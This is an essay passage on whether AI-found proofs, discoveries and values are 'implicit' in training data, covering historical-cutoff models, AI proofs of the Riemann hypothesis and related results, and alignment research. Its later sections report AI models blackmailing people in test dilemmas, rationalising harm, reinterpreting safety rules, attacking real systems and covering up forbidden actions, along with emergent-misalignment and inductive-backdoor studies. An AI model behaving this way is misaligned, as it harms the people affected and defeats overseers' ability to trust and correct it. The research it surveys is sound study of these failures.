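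That is a small step, but the model had to recognise that decoding undoes encoding. It could have learned about arithmetic and ciphers from the old texts, but it had to get the rules of Python from the prompt, so the decoder was not implicit in the texts of 1930 alone.

### Leaks, hints and hindsight

Levine and colleagues call such models "contamination-free by construction", but their own results contradict this. An earlier version of Talkie with seven billion parameters correctly identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and could list some of his laws. The larger version can give some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later text can get into the training data through a wrong date in a library catalogue or a modern introduction to an old book. Further training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues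 used one modern Claude model to judge Talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it, and after this training the smaller version wrote in listicles.

When a model produces a theory from after its cutoff, it is hard to tell whether the model derived the theory or saw it in leaked text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests historical models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and counts correct answers about events after a model's cutoff as evidence of leakage. In the Einstein test, a correct answer about something after the cutoff counts as a success, because a theory might be derivable from earlier texts, whereas nobody could derive the name of the president in 1936 from texts of 1930. If a model produces general relativity but shows no other knowledge of the years after 1911, it is more plausible that it derived the theory. This isn't proof, because a single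 stray footnote about Einstein in the training data could have been enough.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a review of work with historical models, warns that prompting a modern model to behave as if its cutoff were earlier doesn't reliably remove what it learned from later text. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead reword landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms. This prevents a model from simply looking up a familiar phrase, but the model may still recognise the idea.

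Prompts can also reveal too much of the answer. When Hla described the lift to his model, he supplied the very thought experiment that Zahavy regards as the jump. The photoelectric effect raises a similar problem. Heinrich Hertz noticed the effect in 1887, but Philipp Lenard didn't report until 1902 that brighter light doesn't make the ejected electrons more energetic. Including Lenard's finding in a prompt gives new evidence to a model trained on pre-1900 text, but omitting it leaves out the main reason to believe in quanta. Even a prompt that contains only old facts can help the model, because the person who selected them knows which ones turned out to matter.

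Graders have the same advantage. Suppose a model writes 1,024 different theories of gravity and a physicist picks the one that resembles Einstein's. The choice can supply up to log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information that nobody had in 1911. A grader who knows about quanta may also read more into "independent pulses" than the model's other answers justify. Graders also often mark correct answers wrong. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere examined 250 answers marked wrong on physics tests and found that only 12 contained real physics errors. Most of the problems were in the questions, the reference answers and the grading. An unfamiliar but correct version of general relativity would be even harder to grade than an exam answer.

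### Why a small model's failure proves little

Both models are small by current standards, and their training texts are of poor quality. Computers transcribed Talkie's training text from scans of printed pages. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer transcription programs make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

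To separate these problems from the effect of the date, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin", a model of the same design, on web text with the same amount of computing. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and number tasks but worse on tests of knowledge. About half of the gap disappeared when they removed questions nobody could have answered in 1930. They suspect bad scans and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest.

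Levine and colleagues also suggest testing whether such models can reach later inventions and ideas, among them Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. The paper defines an imaginary computing machine and proves that no such machine can determine in every case whether another will ever print a given symbol. Defining the machine took a new idea, but once it is defined, the theorem follows by mathematics available before 1931. The theorem is entailed even if a model can't prove it, and Talkie almost certainly couldn't, even with the definition in its prompt, since related models can barely write a second line of Python.

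## New proofs and the question of who they are new to

Turing's theorem followed from the mathematics of 1930 once he had defined his machine. Every theorem follows in this way from the axioms its proof starts from, so in mathematics a model's conclusions plainly follow from its data. Yet some of the most impressive results from models are proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

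Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns a function that starts from the sum

> ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and that mathematicians extend to complex numbers where the sum itself has no value. Apart from a simple family at the negative even numbers, all the zeros of this function are supposed to have a real part of exactly ½. Their positions govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis implies, for example, that the standard estimate of the number of primes below a trillion, which is about 37.6 billion, is wrong by at most 1.1 million or so.

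### What the axioms contain

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements. Each statement must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier ones, of the form "A" and "If A then B". The usual axioms of mathematics fit on a page, and any large collection of web text contains them. That suggests the following argument:

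1. The training data state the axioms and the rules of logic.
2. The axioms entail every theorem that anyone can prove from them.
3. Whatever the data entail is already implicit in them, and so is not new.
4. A model that proves a theorem therefore adds nothing new.

The second premise is exactly true of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge released the proof as code for the proof checker Lean. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran several independent checks on it and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Those axioms, together with the rules built into Lean, therefore entail the hypothesis.

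But the argument applies to human mathematicians too. Andrew Wiles also knew the axioms before he proved Fermat's last theorem. If Claude added nothing, neither did Wiles, and nobody has discovered a theorem since mathematicians wrote the axioms down in the early twentieth century. A sceptic can accept that conclusion, but then "it adds nothing new" is not a criticism of AI in particular.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same theorem, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. If it had been correct, hardly anyone would have dismissed it as implicit in the textbooks Masullo had studied, even though the axioms entail the theorem no matter who proves it.

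A better reply for the sceptic is that a model is trained on far more text than any person can read, so its proofs may be closer to something in that text. That could well be true, but it is a claim about how similar a proof is to earlier work, not about whether earlier work entails it, and to check it somebody has to compare the particular proof with the related literature. The sceptic could also reply that people chose the axioms. A few people did, but Wiles wasn't one of them, and his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem still counts as new.

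### New to the thinker or new in history

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A child who works out unaided that adding consecutive odd numbers from 1 always gives a square (1 + 3 + 5 = 9) has an idea that is psychologically but not historically creative, because the result has been known for more than two thousand years.

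Both kinds of novelty depend on who has had an idea, not on what the axioms entail. An earlier paper that stated and proved the theorem would rule out historical novelty, but earlier papers that imply the theorem without proving it would not.

VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s, illustrates the difference. It concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids both are sums of a huge number of products, but the determinant has a shortcut that avoids writing them all out. The theorem is that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of it. Only one can be the first in history, but if OpenAI's model worked without seeing Anthropic's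 proof, each proof was new to the model that found it.

"New to the thinker" is harder to define for a model. People usually remember what they have proved, but a model's weights stay the same when it finishes a proof. It could find the same proof tomorrow in a new conversation, and the proof would arguably be new to it again. Historical novelty avoids this problem, so it is the more useful standard for models, even though Boden considered psychological novelty more important for explaining how creative thinking works.

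Boden also distinguished three ways of having a new idea. In combinational creativity, a person joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. In exploratory creativity, the person searches a space of possibilities and accepts its rules. In transformational creativity, the person changes one of the rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. One of Boden's examples of this is August Kekulé's proposal that the benzene molecule is a ring, at a time when chemists thought of such molecules as open chains.

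The May 2026 disproof of Erdős's conjecture about equal distances is mainly combinational, if Mullainathan is right that its small new abstractions served to combine ideas from the literature. A result about fluids is closer to exploration. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, relying heavily on AI, proved that it can, even if no outside force drives the fluid. Tao writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof follows one of the expected paths. They used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao explains in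 *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) that the pair's earlier work on related equations built on results of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

Transformation, Boden's term for creativity that changes the space of possibilities, is harder to find in mathematics. If that space is everything the axioms allow, no proof from those axioms can transform it, and Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem counts only as exploration. Boden's category is more useful if the space is what mathematicians would normally think of trying. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if one is found, may contain a step outside that space.

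### Inside the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Nobody has read the whole of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the original had about 17 million lines of Lean, and that Alpöge estimates a version in ordinary mathematical prose would exceed 250,000 pages. But mathematicians have worked out the proof's general route. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the theorem.

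The estimate is an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers and their powers. It holds throughout long stretches of the number line, which occur as far out as one likes. A zero with a real part above ½ would eventually push the sums over the limit, so there are no such zeros. Riemann had already shown that any zero with a real part between 0 and ½ would have a mirror image with a real part above ½, so there are none of those either.

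The plan for the estimate goes back to Sergei Stepanov. In 1969 Stepanov found a new way to count the solutions of certain equations in finite number systems, where an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis holds. The method builds a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero to a high order, so that its first several derivatives vanish there too. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting a zero of order *m* as *m* zeros. If there are *N* solutions, then

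> *N* × *m* ≤ *d*, and so *N* ≤ *d*/*m*

The higher the order *m*, the tighter the limit on *N*. This seems to fail for ordinary whole numbers, because there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

The new proof uses theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another, to get the effect of a high order. Alpöge and Claude applied the lifts in a chain, each having the same effect as one extra order, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. For sums over the primes up to *x*, the chain has about √*x* lifts, or roughly a thousand for the primes below a million. This is the best candidate for a transformational step, although specialists may find precedents for it.

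Most of the other material comes from the literature. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and on the Langlands programme, a set of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory with the study of symmetry. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Both are early judgements. Rubinstein's own guide for human readers, written with the help of AI, is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved, though the Lean code covers them.

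So nearly all the proof's tools came from other people, but the way it combined them was new. Much the same is true of Wiles's proof, which relied on decades of earlier work on elliptic curves and modular forms.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

Some discoveries consist of putting published facts together. The information scientist Don Swanson named these "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986. His best-known example concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold.

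Swanson noticed a connection between two groups of medical papers. One group reported that fish oil in the diet makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump, and relaxes blood vessels. The other reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have unusually viscous blood, platelets that clump easily and vessels that constrict too readily. The two groups of researchers worked in isolation from each other. Swanson found no paper that proposed fish oil as a treatment, and he proposed it himself, although he was not a doctor and had done no experiments.

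In 1989 doctors published a controlled trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack with cold in five of the eleven who took fish oil and one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. The trial was small, but it gave Swanson's hypothesis its first direct support.

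Swanson said that the hypothesis was implicit in the literature, and regarded this as the discovery. People who say the same of a model's result usually mean to belittle it. The medical papers suggested that fish oil would help but did not entail it. The oil might have thinned the blood too little, or the thick blood might have been a result of the disease rather than a cause, so somebody had to run a trial. In mathematics, if two published theorems together entail a third, the proof is enough to establish it.

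Swanson's idea suits conclusions that follow in a short step from papers nobody has read together. It fits the group theory result that Astra derived from the papers of 2016 and 2019 quite well, but not the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The ingredients of that proof were also public, but combining them was most of the work.

A stranger case involves the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cheapest set of cables that joins a group of towns. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm for finding it and proved that, up to a constant factor, no algorithm that works by comparing costs and makes no random choices could be faster, but they could not determine how fast theirs was. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm without random choices whose running time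 grows in proportion to the number of links. Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that they wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

If the new algorithm also works by comparing costs, the 2002 algorithm must be equally fast, up to a constant factor. For 24 years, anyone could have downloaded and run the 2002 algorithm without knowing it was this fast. An algorithm's speed is about as implicit in the paper that published it as anything can be, but the proof of that speed was new to everyone, including the two people who wrote the algorithm.

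### Subtracting what the tools can do

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes that evaluators judge a person's contribution to a paper by subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the person did it by hand. What remains is the choice of problem, any decisive observation or reformulation, the creation of concepts, the organisation of a theory, and responsibility for the result.

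This standard improves on entailment because it depends on what a real reasoner with limited resources can derive. The spanning tree algorithm's human authors would get very little credit, because their problem was already famous and they say they mainly verified, simplified and clarified the result. Guo lists checking arguments and reorganising explanations among the things AI tools do well. A paper on the zeta function that names Claude as its author similarly credits the model with the argument and its verification, one person with posing the problem and guiding the investigation, and two others with studying the result and taking responsibility for communicating it.

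The case of the Riemann hypothesis is less clear-cut. Alpöge spent months guiding repeated attempts with Claude and chose the simpler problem that led to the method. He also used an internal model, which is not a standard tool. If Anthropic releases an equally capable model next year, the same work by a mathematician will earn less credit under Guo's rule.

A standard that changes with the tools may be sensible for hiring, because a university wants to know what a mathematician can contribute now, but it is a poor way to write history. Guo's rule would also be hard to apply fairly. Once somebody has published a proof, the tools may be trained on it, and even telling a model that a statement is false can help it find a disproof, as Ma's prompt for the Erdős problem showed. A fair test would need a model whose training ended before the proof appeared and a prompt that gave no hints.

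Guo's rule also measures credit rather than novelty, so a proof can be historically new even if the subtraction leaves its human authors no credit. The rule may also undervalue explanation. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians have for new proofs. On that view, Khanna, Putterman and Song could deserve substantial credit for making the algorithm clear, even if a model could have done it for them.

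Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, says that anyone who proves a theorem should, at a minimum, explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. Such an explanation would settle many arguments about what was "already in the data", because it would identify the steps in dispute. Huiberts complains that OpenAI failed to attribute ideas properly when it released 372 results in 719 files.

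### Truth, method and concept

A proof can show people that a statement is true, give them a method they can use elsewhere, or introduce a new concept. It often does more than one of these, but it can do one without the others.

A new result can be surprising or almost expected. Pagel calls the truth of the Riemann hypothesis nearly the least interesting thing about its proof, since computers had checked the first 12 trillion zeros and almost nobody doubted it. If mathematicians were 99 per cent sure of the hypothesis beforehand, learning that it is true gave them less than 0.02 bits of information. They had also expected Erdős's conjecture about distances to be true, but it was disproved. If they were 90 per cent sure of it, the disproof gave them 3.3 bits. The first figure understates the value of proving the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have spent a century proving theorems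 that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true" and can now drop the condition.

A proof can use a new method even when its result is already known. Students at the California Institute of Technology planned a contest in which teams would use AI to solve open problems. After thousands of people signed a letter of protest, the organisers refocused it on new proofs of old results, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Stepanov's work shows why such proofs can be worthwhile. André Weil had already proved the relevant analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in the 1940s, so Stepanov's result wasn't new, but his method became the model for the proof of the hypothesis itself 57 years later.

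In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can understand and use. They argue that OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations was an answer but not yet a solution, because mathematicians also want to know why a statement is true. Torres describes how Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues showed that the Lean proof of that result does not correspond to the written one. This supports part of De Toffoli and Duede's case, because the Lean proof establishes the theorem but doesn't verify the argument that people would learn from.

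It seems too strong to say that a model hasn't solved a problem until people understand the solution, since a correct answer is often what they wanted. People can also come to understand a solution soon after it appears. Alpöge, Buckmaster and the mathematician Matei Coiculescu wrote a readable proof, with heavy AI assistance, that a related set of fluid equations can break down. Five days after the release of the Riemann proof, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000.

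The phrase "implicit in the axioms" applies most naturally to truth. The axioms entailed the Riemann hypothesis, so its proof ruled out nothing that they had left open. People still learned something from the proof, because nobody had known that the axioms entailed the hypothesis.

It is less clear what "already implicit" could mean for a method. The axioms determine which lists of statements count as proofs, so in one sense every valid proof is implicit in them, including every worthless proof of the same theorem. But the axioms don't indicate which of these proofs contains an idea that will work on other problems. Knowing a method is also mostly an ability, like knowing how to multiply, and abilities don't follow logically from statements.

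Axioms can't entail a concept, because a definition, such as Turing's definition of a computing machine, is a decision about how to use a word and is neither true nor false. Any consistent definition is compatible with the axioms, so they don't determine which one to choose. Mathematicians can always replace a new word with its definition, so adding the word never lets them prove anything about the old terms that they couldn't prove before, but it can make a proof short enough to find.

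Pagel expects the Riemann proof to contain new techniques or connections between fields, though nobody has located them yet. If a reader extracts a useful concept from the code and names it, mathematicians will have to decide whether Claude or the reader introduced it. They can't settle that from the axioms, and the answer may depend on whether the code already used the concept as a single idea or only contained its parts.

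## Values and traits that emerge from training

No proof checker can settle whether a value was already in a model's training data. People who say that one was can mean at least four things:

- The text expresses the value often.
- The value best explains the training examples, because a speaker who held it would be likely to produce them.
- Principles stated in the text entail the value.
- The people who wrote the text would endorse the value on reflection.

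The value that a set of texts expresses most often can differ from the value that its stated principles entail. Much American writing of the 1770s took slavery for granted, but the Declaration of Independence says that all men are created equal and have a right to liberty. Since enslaved men are men, this entails that slavery violates their rights. Thomas Jefferson, who drafted the Declaration, owned slaves and also condemned slavery in writing. A model trained on the texts of that decade could learn to accept slavery or to oppose it.

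### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes their two controls, training on secure code and training on insecure code presented as educational, neither of which had this effect. Since the educational examples also contained insecure code, the flaws alone can't explain the change. The educational answers differed in what they suggested about whoever was giving them, because a teacher who writes flawed code for a lesson isn't deceiving anybody.

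Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with 6,000 coding tasks in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance was asked for ten ways to make money quickly, and its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

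A malicious speaker might give bad advice about cars, though such advice neither recommends robbery nor entails that robbery is a good idea. An incompetent mechanic might give the same advice, but GPT-4o already knew most of the right answers, which may have made malice the easier explanation to learn.

The malicious character seems to have come from earlier training. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits a network's internal activity into separate patterns, to look for patterns that became stronger after fine-tuning. In ordinary text, the pattern with the strongest control over misalignment responded to quotations from morally dubious people, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o's activity made its answers misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity made their answers less misaligned.

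Two further results are easier to explain if training switched the model between characters it could already represent than if it taught the model a new one. Reinforcement learning also produced misalignment, although it gives a model only a score for each answer, which carries much less information than a written example. And training on about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated misalignment in the insecure-code model.

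In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that fine-tuning gives the model a general evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each of 822 prompts was to the fine-tuning examples. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be; the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Keeping the content of the examples but changing their format, from advice to code or the reverse, cut misalignment by about half on average.

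This shows that the trait is uneven, but a character could also appear more strongly in settings like those it was learned in. The correlations are for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, and single answers are harder to predict. The prediction also depends on measurements inside the original model, so the background knowledge *K* has to include that model.

The rest of the training data also matters. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to between 27 and 35 per cent of prompts from outside those subjects. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used the same three kinds of advice to train six models, but half of the data was ordinary chat. Only one of the six became significantly misaligned, at 18 per cent. The two studies are not strictly comparable, but Wang and colleagues also found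 that the mixture mattered when they varied it for GPT-4o. Misalignment appeared when subtly wrong answers made up 25 per cent of the health data, but code required 75 per cent.

If some premises entail a conclusion, adding more premises can't change that. But more evidence can make an explanation less likely. For example, evidence that a speaker is usually helpful makes it less likely that the speaker is malicious. So when people say that a malicious trait was implicit in the bad advice, the relation *R* has to be explanation rather than entailment.

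### Old names for birds

A harmless experiment shows the same process more clearly. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the model answers with a nineteenth-century name no longer in use. Afterwards the model often behaved as if it were living in that century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said the US had 38 states.

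There were 38 U.S. states from 1876 to 1889, and this fact was presumably in GPT-4.1's earlier training data. Training on the bird names only changed which of two answers the model gave, since the names contain no information about states.

Betley and colleagues explain the result with Bayes' theorem, which says how evidence *D* should change the odds between two hypotheses *A* and *B*:

> *P*(*A*|*D*) / *P*(*B*|*D*) = *P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*) × *P*(*D*|*A*) / *P*(*D*|*B*)

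Suppose a nineteenth-century speaker would give an outdated name half the time and a modern assistant would do so once in a hundred times. Each outdated name then favours a nineteenth-century speaker by 50 to 1, and 208 of them do so by about 10³⁵³ to 1, which would outweigh almost any initial preference for a modern assistant.

A third hypothesis, that the speaker belongs to the nineteenth century only when naming birds, fits the examples just as well as *A*. More bird names can't distinguish the two, so which one the model learns depends on their initial odds. Betley and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1's earlier training data included many texts by people from the nineteenth century and none by anyone who belonged to that century only when naming birds. This is Goodman's problem about emeralds again, and here the preference for one generalisation over the other probably came from that earlier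 data.

The 208 examples are in the dataset because researchers in 2025 chose them for an experiment. But fine-tuning rewards a model for answering as a certain speaker would, not for working out who compiled the dataset. "Best explains the examples" is therefore ambiguous, because the best explanation of a speaker's words may differ from the best explanation of why they are in the data.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma on several tasks, including one in which the model always had to choose the safer of two options. In many cases, the training in effect added nearly the same pattern to the model's internal activity whatever the text was about. For the safe choices, the words closest to this pattern included "cautious" and "lowering", along with words for "reduce" in Chinese and other languages. They propose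 that the model already represents such general concepts, and that fine-tuning pushes it towards one of them because this improves its answers. The push then affects everything else that depends on the concept.

Sometimes the concept has a much weaker connection with the examples. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to name only Israeli dishes, it began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Many people who cook Israeli food don't hold those views, so naming the dishes is weak evidence of holding them. Betley and colleagues say they can explain such results afterwards but have no general theory for predicting them.

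### Favourite teams and forced choices

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on 99 examples in which it named a sports team from the American South as its favourite, and another copy on 98 examples that named teams from coastal states. Since the South is associated with conservatives and the coasts with liberals, he predicted beforehand that the copies would move apart politically. He asked each copy nine political questions, answered on a scale from 0 to 9, and the prediction failed.

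Both copies changed in much the same way. They supported the right to bear arms more than the original model did, which is usually a conservative position, but they also supported abortion. Both often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, while the original rated it 5. The copies also had trouble explaining their answers. The southern one occasionally rated its support for gay marriage at 1. When asked why, it sometimes defended the rating, sometimes wrote that it should have said 9, and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right.

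Terry suggests that the training may just have taught the copies to voice opinions, which the original model tended to avoid, or made them less coherent. The study covers one model and two small datasets, so it doesn't refute the result about Israeli food. But it shows that we can't reliably predict a model's values from what people with the same tastes tend to believe. It also raises the question of whether such changeable answers express values at all.

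Mazeika and colleagues proposed a way to find out in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and tried to explain the choices by giving each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it. In their formula, the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

> Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where *μ* is an outcome's average utility, *σ* is how much that utility varies, and Φ is the normal distribution's standard way of converting a difference into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both values of *σ* are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 per cent of the time. If a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, no utilities will fit its choices well.

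The formula fitted larger models better, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow, including some that nobody wanted. For instance, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It's unlikely that much of the training text states this ranking, and even less likely that its writers would endorse it on reflection.

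Critics doubt that such rankings are values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argued in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that models' answers to questions about values can change with trivial details of format, and that forcing a model to choose can suggest a preference it doesn't express when allowed to answer neutrally. A person made to choose between two identical cups will also pick one, without preferring it. A consistent lean is still a real property of a model, and could matter if someone used the model to make such choices. But calling it a value suggests that it also guides the model when the question takes another form, which needs separate evidence.

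### Putting values in on purpose

Developers can also add text to the training data to give a model particular values. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues did this from the start of training with 6.9-billion-parameter models. Adding documents in which AI systems behave well reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent, while adding documents about misaligned AI increased them. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The simplest of the four meanings applies here, because the models came to behave more like the AI systems their data described most often.

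Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of stopping a Claude model from committing blackmail, sabotage and similar acts in fictional dilemmas:

| Additional training data | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens in which an AI resists similar temptations | 15% |
| About as much, with the AI reasoning about its ethics and values | about 3% |
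| 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice was the least similar to the test, since the person has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much data that more closely resembled the test. The quality of the advice was crucial. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent.

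A likely reason is that examples of good behaviour without stated reasons fit too many explanations. An AI that doesn't take a chance to blackmail somebody may object to blackmail, may not have noticed the chance, or may have expected to be caught. Stated reasons rule out most of these alternatives. Kutasov and colleagues similarly hypothesize that the advice teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers, though they say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

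Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested more directly whether the same examples can support different values. They first trained two models on documents explaining an assistant's preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One model's documents attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other's to a fondness for America. They then fine-tuned both models on identical conversations in which an assistant states these preferences. Afterwards, the model trained on the affordability explanation preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

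The conversations therefore didn't determine either value. The whole of each model's training data did state one, in the documents it had read earlier.

The same method also reduced misaligned behaviour in tests like Anthropic's blackmail experiment, from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Models that had learned only rules sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify a harmful act, and one model did this 20 per cent of the time. Adding more detailed rules reduced that figure to 12 per cent, while explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2 per cent.

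Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' results, Lindsey (2026), writing for another team at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' account. They found that training on scenes like those in their test improved the test score but not a broader assessment, and they warn that their tests cover only some of the ways a model can misbehave. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other systems have since attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. A score near zero is therefore not enough to conclude that a model has absorbed the principle its training data explain.

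### From "is" to "ought"

None of these experiments shows that a value follows from the data the way a theorem follows from axioms. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morals pass from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the second can follow from the first. Many philosophers have taken this to mean that a valid argument with a moral conclusion must have a moral premise.

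Arthur Prior pointed out in 1960 that this can't be quite right, because "Lind designed the bridge" entails "Lind designed the bridge or Lind was wrong to refuse the nets". Charles Pigden later answered that this argument stays valid if we replace "wrong" with "quick", "eager" or any other word of the same grammatical type. He proved that, in standard logic, a word missing from the premises of a valid argument can appear in the conclusion only if it can be replaced in this way. This applies to non-moral words such as "hedgehog" too, so the gap is not peculiar to morality.

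The Tarn corpus contains no moral words. A philosopher might try to derive a verdict on Lind from it by defining "wrong" as, for example, "causing suffering that one could have avoided". But that definition is disputed, and it would belong to the background *K*, not to the corpus.

Real training data, by contrast, are full of moral claims. Suppose we add two sentences to the corpus:

9. It is wrong to refuse a cheap precaution that would probably save lives.
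10. The nets were cheap and would probably have saved the builders.

The corpus now entails that Lind was wrong, and the argument requires no suppositions. Hume's is-ought gap doesn't block the conclusion, because sentence 9 is already an "ought" claim.

However, if we deal with contradictions in the corpus by treating it as a record of what people wrote, the gap between factual and moral claims returns, because "Someone wrote that refusing a cheap precaution is wrong" is not itself a moral claim.

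Even a valid moral argument may not give a model a value. Kutasov and colleagues quote the sort of reasoning that models often wrote before resorting to blackmail. The model noted that using a man's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", then argued that its goal was too important to give up. It recognised the objection but didn't act on it. Another true statement would not have helped, just as it would not have helped Lewis Carroll's Tortoise, which accepted an argument's premises but wouldn't draw the conclusion.

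### What people commit themselves to

The philosopher Robert Brandom offers a looser relation than entailment in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his account, asserting something is like making a move in a game where the players keep score of one another's commitments. Anyone who makes an assertion is also committed to what follows from it, whether or not they notice. This includes conclusions that depend on the meanings of ordinary words. For example, someone who says "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" is also committed to "Princeton is east of Pittsburgh".

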